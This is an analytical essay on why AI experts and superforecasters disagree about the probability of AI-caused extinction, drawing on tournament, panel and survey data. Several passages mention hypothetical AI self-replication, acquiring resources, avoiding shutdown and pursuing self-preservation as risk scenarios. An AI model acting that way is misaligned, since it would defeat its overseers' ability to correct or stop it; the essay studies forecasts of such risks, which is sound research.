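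Ordinary optimism and pessimism can also make a ratio grow. Suppose disaster requires a chain of steps, such as building a powerful AI, giving it bad goals and failing to stop it. If experts think each step is 1.4 times as likely as superforecasters do, the ratio will be about 5.4 after five steps (1.4 to the fifth power) and about 7.5 after a sixth, from catastrophe to extinction. These numbers are close to the real ones, but only because the example uses the 1.4 from the medians. The ratio would grow just as much in forecasts of a company opening six shops in a row. It would be evidence that severity matters only if it grew more along a chain of disasters than along a harmless chain of the same length.

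Comparing forecasts across dates keeps severity more nearly constant, since extinction is equally complete whenever it happens. The tournament asked about AI extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Experts' medians were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%, and superforecasters' were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%. The experts' median was therefore 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. If severity had multiplied experts' estimates by the same amount each time, this ratio would have stayed constant.

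The ratio is largest for 2030, the nearest date. This might be because extinction by then is more frightening, as it would kill the person answering, but a simpler explanation is that experts thought dangerous AI could arrive sooner. A ratio based on 0.0001% is also hard to take very seriously, because few people can tell one chance in a million from one in ten million.

### Questions with nothing to dread

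The two groups largely agreed on harmless questions, as we would expect if severity explains the gap. According to a passage from the Institute's report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they differed little or not at all on three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests in 2030. Both groups thought AI with general human-level abilities would probably exist by 2100, although experts were a little more confident.

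Experts and superforecasters did disagree on some harmless questions. The median forecast for when an AI would pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, was 2045 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. Experts also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $65 million, while superforecasters expected $35 million. Dread can't easily explain either difference, so experts probably expected faster progress for other reasons.

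Expecting faster progress doesn't by itself explain the gap on extinction. A Turing test passed in 2045 leaves 55 years in the century, and one passed in 2060 leaves 40. If the risk were zero before the test was passed and the same every year after, the earlier date would raise the total risk by a factor of only about 1.4. When the Institute asked participants after the tournament to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070, the median superforecaster still put extinction by 2100 at 1%, while AI experts said 6%. So the groups must disagree mostly about what happens after such AI exists.

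This fits the severity account, but the tournament's questions about the most terrible events were usually also the ones with the least data. Astral Codex Ten observes that the groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, for example on global warming or how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, including global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

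Natural plagues are a useful exception because they are severe and have a long history. Alexander estimates that the historical rate implies about a 20% chance of a major one between the tournament and 2100. Experts gave 8% and superforecasters 4%, presumably going lower because medicine has improved. Dread evidently didn't outweigh the evidence in either group, though it could still have raised the experts' answer from, say, 6% to 8%.

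### People who give high estimates for one risk give them for others

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants' estimates were highly correlated across topics. Those who gave higher probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear disasters.

A severity effect would produce this correlation, because someone who is easily frightened by mass death should inflate their estimate of it whatever the cause. The correlation also makes high AI estimates harder to explain purely by what people believe about AI, since knowing how language models work shouldn't make anyone more worried about nuclear missiles.

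Karger discussed a different explanation with Rodriguez and Harris, which is that people may disagree about how fragile the world is, or about whether governments generally respond well to new dangers. Someone who thinks institutions fail under pressure has reason to worry about pandemics, nuclear crises and AI all at once. The risks can also be linked directly, because an AI might draw a country into a nuclear war or help someone make a pathogen.

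The correlation could also come from how people use numbers. One participant may write 1% to mean "very unlikely", and another may write 0.001% to mean the same thing. The first will then give higher probabilities for every rare disaster without being more afraid.

The tournament's own data could help separate these explanations. If numerical habits are responsible, people who give high estimates for disasters should also give high estimates for equally unlikely harmless events, whereas that correlation should be much weaker if dread is responsible. A belief that the world is fragile would be harder to separate from dread, because it also applies mainly to bad events. Questions about how well institutions cope with minor problems might distinguish the two.

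### The best predictors of other people gave lower estimates

Participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source the tournament covered. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, well below the 12% for AI experts as a whole and slightly above the 2.13% for superforecasters.

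This could mean that the severity effect disappears in people with clearer judgment. If people who are better at predicting others also tend to be better at predicting the world, the lower estimates deserve more trust, and something must have inflated the higher ones, possibly dread.

But the result could arise because most people assume that others think somewhat as they do. Suppose two participants are guessing the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and each guesses halfway between that figure and their own estimate. The one who believes 20% will guess about 10.2% and miss by nearly ten percentage points, while the one who believes 0.1% will guess 0.24% and miss by about a seventh of a point. If the score depends on the error in percentage points, the person with the low estimate will score far better, even though both made the same mistake and neither necessarily knows more about AI.

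Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters came out ahead because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may have known what their colleagues would say. This would explain why superforecasters beat experts, but not why the better-scoring experts gave lower estimates than other experts.

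The finding therefore supports the severity account only if people who are good at predicting other people are also good at predicting distant events. Some evidence supports that link on short-run questions, but nobody can check it for questions about 2100.

### Extreme about the distant future

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports the finding closest to the suspicion that severity inflates probabilities. The strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

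Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. A forecast for 2024 can soon be checked, but most participants will never learn whether their forecasts for 2100 were right. This bias doesn't depend on the severity of the outcome, since an optimist could show it when forecasting that AI will cure every disease by 2100.

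The severity account also predicts extreme long-range forecasts, because the long-range questions included the worst outcomes, while many short-range ones were about things like test scores and costs. Comparing harmless distant questions with grave near ones would separate this account from the explanation that people give extreme forecasts when nobody can check them. If the lack of checking is the cause, people strongly concerned about AI risk should also give unusual answers about, for example, the cost of computing in 2100, whereas if dread is the cause, they should give unusual answers about extinction even for 2030.

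Forecasters who give ordinary forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100 might not be biased. Someone who believes that AI will be safe until it reaches a certain level of ability, around 2050, and very dangerous after that should give forecasts like these. The pattern is suspicious mainly because it makes the view hard to test, but the view could still be right.

The overestimates of other people's forecasts are even weaker evidence about the effect of severity. We would expect them from anyone with an unusual opinion who assumes that others partly share it. Someone who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million might likewise underestimate the experts' forecasts. The overestimates do suggest that strong proponents thought their views were closer to everyone else's than they were, which may have given them less reason to question their numbers.

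### Few people changed their minds

The Institute hoped that months of discussion would bring the groups' views closer together, and it offered money for persuasive arguments. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues wrote that neither side "materially moved the other's views".

The tournament results are some evidence against the idea that thinking about catastrophe raises everyone's estimates. In the message experiments, people often raised their answers after a few minutes with an article or a video. Superforecasters spent months on questions about the death of most of humanity, in teams that included people who considered it a serious possibility, and their estimates stayed low. Perhaps practised forecasters resist the effect, or perhaps it is strongest the first time someone thinks about extinction and fades afterwards.

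The experts' 3% estimate didn't fall much, even though they repeatedly considered the question alongside calm and skilled sceptics. This suggests that it wasn't a passing reaction to a frightening question. But dread could still have influenced the estimate, because many AI experts had formed their views before the tournament. A number that dread helped to produce years earlier could survive as a settled belief supported by good arguments.

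According to Astral Codex Ten, the Institute asked a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not.

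## Follow-up studies of the disagreement

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with participants' forecasts. These questions covered weapons, climate technology and AI progress. Some of the AI questions were about harmless achievements, such as winning a mathematics medal, so they help to show whether experts give higher probabilities only when the outcome is terrible.

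### Higher numbers for harmless milestones

AI did much better than either group expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They also scored surprisingly high on three standard AI tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

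| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average of these four | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 (still open) | 9% | 1% | 9 |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Bostrom is a philosopher who has written about AGI's dangers.

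Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal, while superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Severity can't explain that gap, because the outcome is harmless. Experts must have had some other reason for giving higher numbers, such as knowing the field better or being more enthusiastic about it. That reason probably raised their extinction forecasts too, because an AI would have to become very capable before it could kill everyone. Some of the gap on extinction would then exist even among people who felt no dread.

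It is harder to say how much. The ratio between the groups tends to be larger for outcomes that superforecasters thought less likely. It was about 2 for an outcome they put at 20%, nearly 4 for one at 2.3%, and 9 for one at 1%. For AI extinction, which they put at 0.38%, it was about 8. Five questions are too few to establish a pattern, and some people may find AGI frightening in itself. But the groups differed by a factor of nine on a question that involved no deaths. The ratio may therefore be larger for extinction than for catastrophe because extinction is less likely, rather than because it is worse.

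These results can be reconciled with the groups' near agreement on benchmark scores for 2030. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports a similar pattern, with participants agreeing much more about near-term AI outcomes in general than about AI risk. Two people can agree on the most likely score and still disagree about the chance of a surprisingly high one. Suppose both people's forecasts follow a bell curve centered on 60, with a standard deviation of 15 points for one and 10 for the other. The first person, who is less certain, gives a score above 80 a chance of about 9%, and the second gives it about 2%. In the same way, greater uncertainty about AI would raise the probabilities a person gives to both extinction and wonderful outcomes.

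Disagreement about progress doesn't explain the whole gap, however. When both groups assumed human-level AI by 2070, experts still gave extinction six times the probability that superforecasters did. Severity could have contributed to this remaining gap, but we can't tell from the benchmark questions whether it did.

### Could worry have raised the milestone forecasts?

Dread might still raise forecasts indirectly. People who are frightened of AI may come to believe that it is advancing quickly, partly because this makes their fear easier to justify. They would then give high forecasts for medals and test scores, even though those outcomes are not frightening in themselves.

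If fear had inflated the experts' forecasts of AI progress, we would expect those forecasts to be too high, but they were too low. Experts gave less than a 10% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. It is still possible that calm experts would have said 2% and that fear pushed them towards the right answer by luck, but in that case fear made their forecasts more accurate.

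The four results are also weaker evidence than they look, because language models generally improved faster than people expected, and that alone could have raised all the scores.

The climate questions give another reason to doubt that dread explains the experts' forecasts of progress. By 2024, machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air were capturing only 0.01 million tonnes a year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts again expected faster progress, but this progress would reduce the danger, and it's hard to see why fear of climate change would make someone expect solutions sooner. Perhaps specialists expect a lot from the technologies they study, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and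 less accurate on climate.

Some outside evidence on who underestimates AI comes from contests in forecasting AI benchmarks, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and kept doing so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The contests don't add much evidence until someone resolves this conflict.

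### Being right about 2025 and being right about 2100

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so their accuracy gives little reason to trust one more than the other about extinction. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. By comparison, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

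Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who expect the world to carry on as before do well on such questions. That expectation usually serves people well, but relying on it would be disastrous if AI caused a sudden break.

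The accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. The Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, and the more accurate groups did not consistently rate the risks by 2100 higher or lower than the less accurate groups did.

Participants who were good at predicting real events, a more direct test of judgment than predicting other people's forecasts, did not give lower estimates of risk. This weakens one apparent point in favour of the severity account, which is that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe.

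The lack of correlation doesn't rule out bias in the high estimates. Someone could forecast benchmark scores and hydrogen prices accurately and still give extinction too high a probability because it horrifies them. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030, and some are about deaths in public health emergencies and from nuclear weapons. Accuracy on those would be better evidence, though even those outcomes are far milder than extinction.

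### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Institute ran a follow-up study with fewer people and much more conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The 22 participants formed two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

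The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below a very low level, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is slightly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
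| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The Institute recruited people for their opposing opinions, so these medians don't measure how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. If dread inflates some people's estimates, this selection would also tend to put those people in the concerned group. The study is more useful for its evidence about why the two sides disagreed.

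The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both sides could describe each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Those three were therefore responding to news about how well society might deal with the danger, while the severity of extinction stayed the same over those two months.

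At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. Concerned participants mostly chose arguments about likelihood, such as that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the right goals and that competition makes companies careless. Sceptics listed much more often the argument that we should be very cautious about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. One sceptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying.

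These sceptics were following Price's rule. The arguments the concerned participants chose are only weak evidence that severity didn't affect their probabilities, because people may not notice such an effect, as with the weather forecasters in Southeast Asia.

### The best questions for 2030

Participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into quick forecasting questions and chose a few for longer study.

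One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%. They would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1% if it happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't.

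Even so, this question would do little to settle the argument. For the pair of opponents in the middle of the ranking, the gap was 22.7 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would reduce it by about 5%, to an expected 21.48 points (the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants think each one is).

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If people are consistent, the average of the estimates they might hold later has to equal the one they hold now:

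P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, given yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, given no).

The report gives an example of a concerned participant who puts catastrophe at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Without that result, the estimate would rise to 29.7%, and 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% comes to 25%. A sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later holding an estimate of 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate must therefore expect that estimate to change very little, whatever their reasons for holding it.

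The figure may be small for other reasons. Better questions may exist, and what happens by 2030 may be weak evidence about the seventy years after that. The participants also gave no forecasts for several surprises happening together, which might change their minds more than any single surprise.

The 5% is compatible with a severity effect, because extinction will be just as bad in 2030 as it is now, whatever METR finds, but it is also compatible with a disagreement about what happens later in the century. It is more telling that both groups named events that would change their estimates considerably. The concerned group's most informative questions were mainly about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics' were mainly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. If an estimate came from dread alone, there would be no reason for progress in safety research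 to change it.

Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds for good reasons. An inflated estimate could therefore spread through a group to people who feel no particular dread, though the study didn't test for this.

### Nearly agreeing about the next thousand years

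The gap narrowed when participants considered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, which included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

So the sceptics didn't think that AI would probably stay harmless. Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would very likely exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas (the concerned group gave this a probability of 88%, and the sceptics 90%). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

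Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups differ on how soon AI will far surpass people in everything, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. They also report broader differences in worldview, including how much to trust long theoretical arguments. The groups could disagree on any of these points even if they found extinction equally horrifying.

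But the thousand-year question both gave AI much longer to cause harm and included harms milder than existential catastrophe. If severity inflated the concerned group's probabilities more than the sceptics', including milder harms would also shrink the gap. Besides, since no probability exceeds 100%, the concerned group's answer could be at most about three times the sceptics' 30%.

The longer period can't explain the sceptics' answers if they think the danger is spread evenly over time. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years gives about 2.7% in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. The sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, less than a twentieth of that. Either they expect most of the danger after 2100, as their date of 2450 suggests, or the milder harms make up a large part of their 30%.

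Researchers could better explain the agreement by also asking both groups about existential catastrophe within a thousand years and about the broad set of harms by 2100. If the sceptics gave, say, a 20% chance of existential catastrophe within a thousand years, the longer period would explain most of the agreement. If they gave 1%, the milder harms would explain most of it.

In one closer comparison with the same deadline, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe. Severity could explain why the ratio was higher for the worse outcome, as it was in the tournament. But the sceptics also argued that people in remote places would be hard to kill and that a disaster on this scale would provoke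 a strong response. Either way, a 32-fold gap on the deaths of billions shows that the groups disagree about much more than whether anyone would survive.

### A new panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks similar questions regularly through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's results can be compared only loosely with those of the 2022 tournament, because the experts are different. The Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, including 97 think-tank researchers and 60 economists, as well as computer scientists and people who work in industry. The tournament's experts were specialists in AI or other global risks. If LEAP's experts are less worried than the tournament's, the reason may be that the Institute asked different people.

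The superforecasters are more comparable. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they earned the title largely on geopolitical questions.

Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

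Superforecasters also expected a nearer milestone slightly sooner than experts did. They forecast that AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028, while experts forecast 2030. Superforecasters had changed their minds more since 2025. On a ten-point scale of technology's importance to society, they raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed more than half of the gap between the groups in nine months.

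The 2026 panel may therefore be a better test than the tournament of whether severity inflates probabilities. In 2022, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which gave them a reason unrelated to severity to assign extinction a higher probability. If LEAP's experts still give catastrophe a much higher probability than its superforecasters do, different timelines for AGI can no longer explain the gap.

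The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined with the same 10% threshold as in the tournament. Participants considered one scenario in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Expert median, slow progress | Expert median, rapid progress |
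|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute's summary gives no superforecaster medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether the earlier gap between experts and superforecasters remains. The experts' estimates were lower than the tournament experts' 12% even in the rapid scenario, but that may be because the two groups of experts had different members.

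The outcome is equally severe in both scenarios, but changing only how fast AI develops raised the experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 fivefold, so they were responding to something besides the number of deaths. Dread could still have multiplied both estimates equally, as it could have in the percentage and odds surveys.

The panel also estimated the probability of catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario the median was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of nearly 7%, again with about 5% left for other causes. Subtracting medians is crude, but the results suggest that experts didn't raise their estimates of other disasters when they imagined very powerful AI, as one might expect if the scenario had put them in a more fearful mood.

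The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave it a higher probability (70%) than experts (62%) or the public (35%). The public's estimate was the lowest, though one might expect ordinary people to be the most easily frightened.

If superforecasters also gave well under the experts' 2% and 10% on the catastrophe question, the gap would appear only on the gravest outcome, as the severity account predicts. But the gap could also mean that superforecasters expect a disaster that kills fifty people to make governments act before another kills hundreds of millions. Some LEAP participants gave that reason for doubting that an AI catastrophe would ever reach the 10% threshold.

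## Other explanations for the gap

AI experts in the tournament gave extinction about eight times the probability that superforecasters did, and a severity effect is only one possible reason. Most of the other explanations don't require dread, but it could still contribute to several of them, for example by influencing who becomes an expert on AI risk.

### Who became an expert, and who stayed

The two groups came from rather different communities. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about extinction, especially from AI. Some of the experts may have entered the field because they already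 rated the risk high, before they knew much about it.

This could move the median a long way. If, to take invented figures, 80% of the experts who had been to a meetup and 28% of the others put AI extinction above 3%, half of all the experts would be above 3% (0.42 × 80% + 0.58 × 28% ≈ 50%). The median would then be 3%, as it was in the tournament. If only 9% had been to a meetup, as among the superforecasters, about a third would be above 3% and the median would be lower. It might be much lower, because a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The 42% attendance figure covers experts of every kind, so the share among AI specialists may differ. Comparing attendees with non-attendees inside each group would show the size of the effect.

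Effective altruism doesn't easily explain the gap on nuclear weapons, though. Toby Ord, an influential figure in the movement, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the century from 2021 at about 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. Experts influenced by that outlook should have given high estimates for AI and low ones for nuclear weapons. But the nuclear experts put extinction at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure, even though extinction is a narrower event than existential catastrophe. Their estimate was also about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for AI.

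Perhaps every field that studies a catastrophic risk attracts people who are worried about it, since someone who thinks nuclear war is unlikely has less reason to spend a career on it. That would explain both gaps, but not why people who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give them for the others.

The AI researcher survey helps test whether effective altruists are responsible for the tournament experts' high estimates, because AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI conferences, whatever they think about catastrophe. If effective altruists were responsible, this broader sample should give lower estimates. Its medians in 2023 were higher, at least 5% compared with the experts' 3%, even when the question had a 100-year limit. The comparison is rough, because the survey also counted permanent disempowerment, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to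 answer a survey about its future.

Narayanan and Kapoor think selection starts earlier. In their view, people become AI researchers largely because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably think the change might be for the worse. This kind of selection would also explain why experts gave higher probabilities to harmless milestones. They add that in the AI safety community a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment, which would raise the numbers people state without new evidence.

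They suspect forecasters of a similar bias, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. A reader of the tournament announcement points out that some forecasters with excellent records, including the group Samotsvety, give AI higher risks than the average superforecaster does. That could reflect good judgment or the same overlap, and we can't tell which from a few examples chosen after the fact.

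Selection may also have continued during the tournament. Another reader reports that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. It is unusual for a busy specialist to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers, and this reader suggests that the experts who stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas. Suppose the experts began evenly divided between worried and unworried, and 60% of the worried stayed but only 38% of the unworried. Then 51% would have dropped out overall, and the worried would make up 61% of those left. If worried experts were more likely to stay, the experts who left should have given lower first forecasts than those who stayed. One participant gave other reasons for staying, which were having made a commitment, wanting more forecasting in the world, and the money.

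The same reader expects people who are concerned about AI to score higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. This explanation is close to the severity account. If anxious people overestimate disasters because they find them so awful, then personality determines who has the severity effect. The clean test could check whether anxious participants react more strongly than others when the escaped AI system kills everyone.

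Some people might enter AI safety because the thought of extinction horrified them. Surveying students when they enter the field and again five years later would show whether their estimates were high from the start or rose as they learned more. But a high estimate at the start could have come from dread or from a good argument.

### Do people who know more worry more?

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether differences in what experts know explain their disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and about 10% responded. They rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.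 Most respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Knowledge of a different idea, scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), was associated with a bigger difference on whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Among those who knew it well, 15% thought we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

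Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The arguments may be good enough to worry people who learn them. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the arguments silly probably stop reading before they learn the vocabulary.

A small group could also have produced much of the correlation. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They know the vocabulary because they use it at work. If their familiarity with it was about two points higher than everyone else's, which is plausible, they would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2 by themselves, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

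Field also ran an experiment, which in principle avoids this problem. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts: an explanation of the risk by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about other technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but too little to establish an effect, and the change was about the same for all four texts. If dread drove experts' views, the vivid scenario should have raised concern more than the others. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a literature, so the result is weak evidence against the knowledge explanation too.

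The survey does provide some evidence that experts can separate probability from concern. Although 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both, which is sensible under Price's rule.

### The numbers on the reading list

Tournament participants received background material that included earlier estimates of AI risk. A reader of the Institute's posts counted seven estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The reader suspects that the experts were reluctant to give numbers far from 5%, and that superforecasters were less influenced by the estimates and noticed that most of them came from one community.

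Both groups had the same list, so it can explain the gap only if it influenced the experts more. It may have, but there is little evidence of this. The experts' median of 3% is close to the numbers on the list, but it is also close to the answers AI researchers give in surveys without such a list. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, which is higher than any number on the list. The list may also have lowered some answers. One participant, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, thinks others saw 10% as the pessimists' figure and didn't want to look more extreme.

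People can also anchor on a method. One participant recalled that about an eighth of their group took a published forecast that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps and put in their own numbers. People who have little idea about any of the steps may give each one a middling probability. Six steps at 60% give a result of 4.7%, while dividing the same story into ten steps at 60% gives 0.6%. Someone could therefore get close to either group's median mainly by choosing how many steps to use.

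The public's answers raise a much larger worry about anchoring, because they fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands when people saw examples of rare events and then answered in odds. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected tournament participants to be less affected, because most experts already had views on these risks, so the form of the question would matter less, and because superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public.

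That seems right, but a reader replied that "less affected" could still mean heavily affected. Suppose that answering in odds, with examples of rare events, lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold, and that both groups were still less affected than the public. The experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000, so the experts' figure would be slightly lower than the superforecasters'. There is no particular reason to expect reductions of those sizes, but the example shows that we can't be sure the gap would survive a change of answer scale until someone tests it on these groups.

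Severity could also affect participants' estimates through the list. If dread inflated the earlier estimates, even a calm participant who stayed near them would give an inflated estimate. The problem may also get worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's medians are now public, and that forecasters who earn money for predicting one another have a reason to stay close to those medians. Future estimates could converge without anyone having learned anything about AI. A future tournament could measure the list's effect by giving half of its participants a list of mostly low estimates.

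### How rarely disasters happen, and how AI might differ

The groups may also disagree about how to reason about something that has never happened. Forecasters often distinguish the outside view, which starts from how often similar things have happened, from the inside view, which starts from the details of the case. A commenter on the tournament announcement thinks the dispute about AI was mostly about which view to use.

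Superforecasters built their records on questions where the outside view works well, and the tournament teams' arguments for low estimates often relied on it. The teams pointed out that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed, and that events killing a tenth of humanity are extremely rare. One superforecaster recalled that many colleagues saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Arguments for high estimates relied more on how AI would differ from earlier technologies. On this view, a system that can improve itself and anticipate attempts to stop it is dangerous in a way that no bomb or virus is, so the record of bombs and viruses is a poor guide to the risk.

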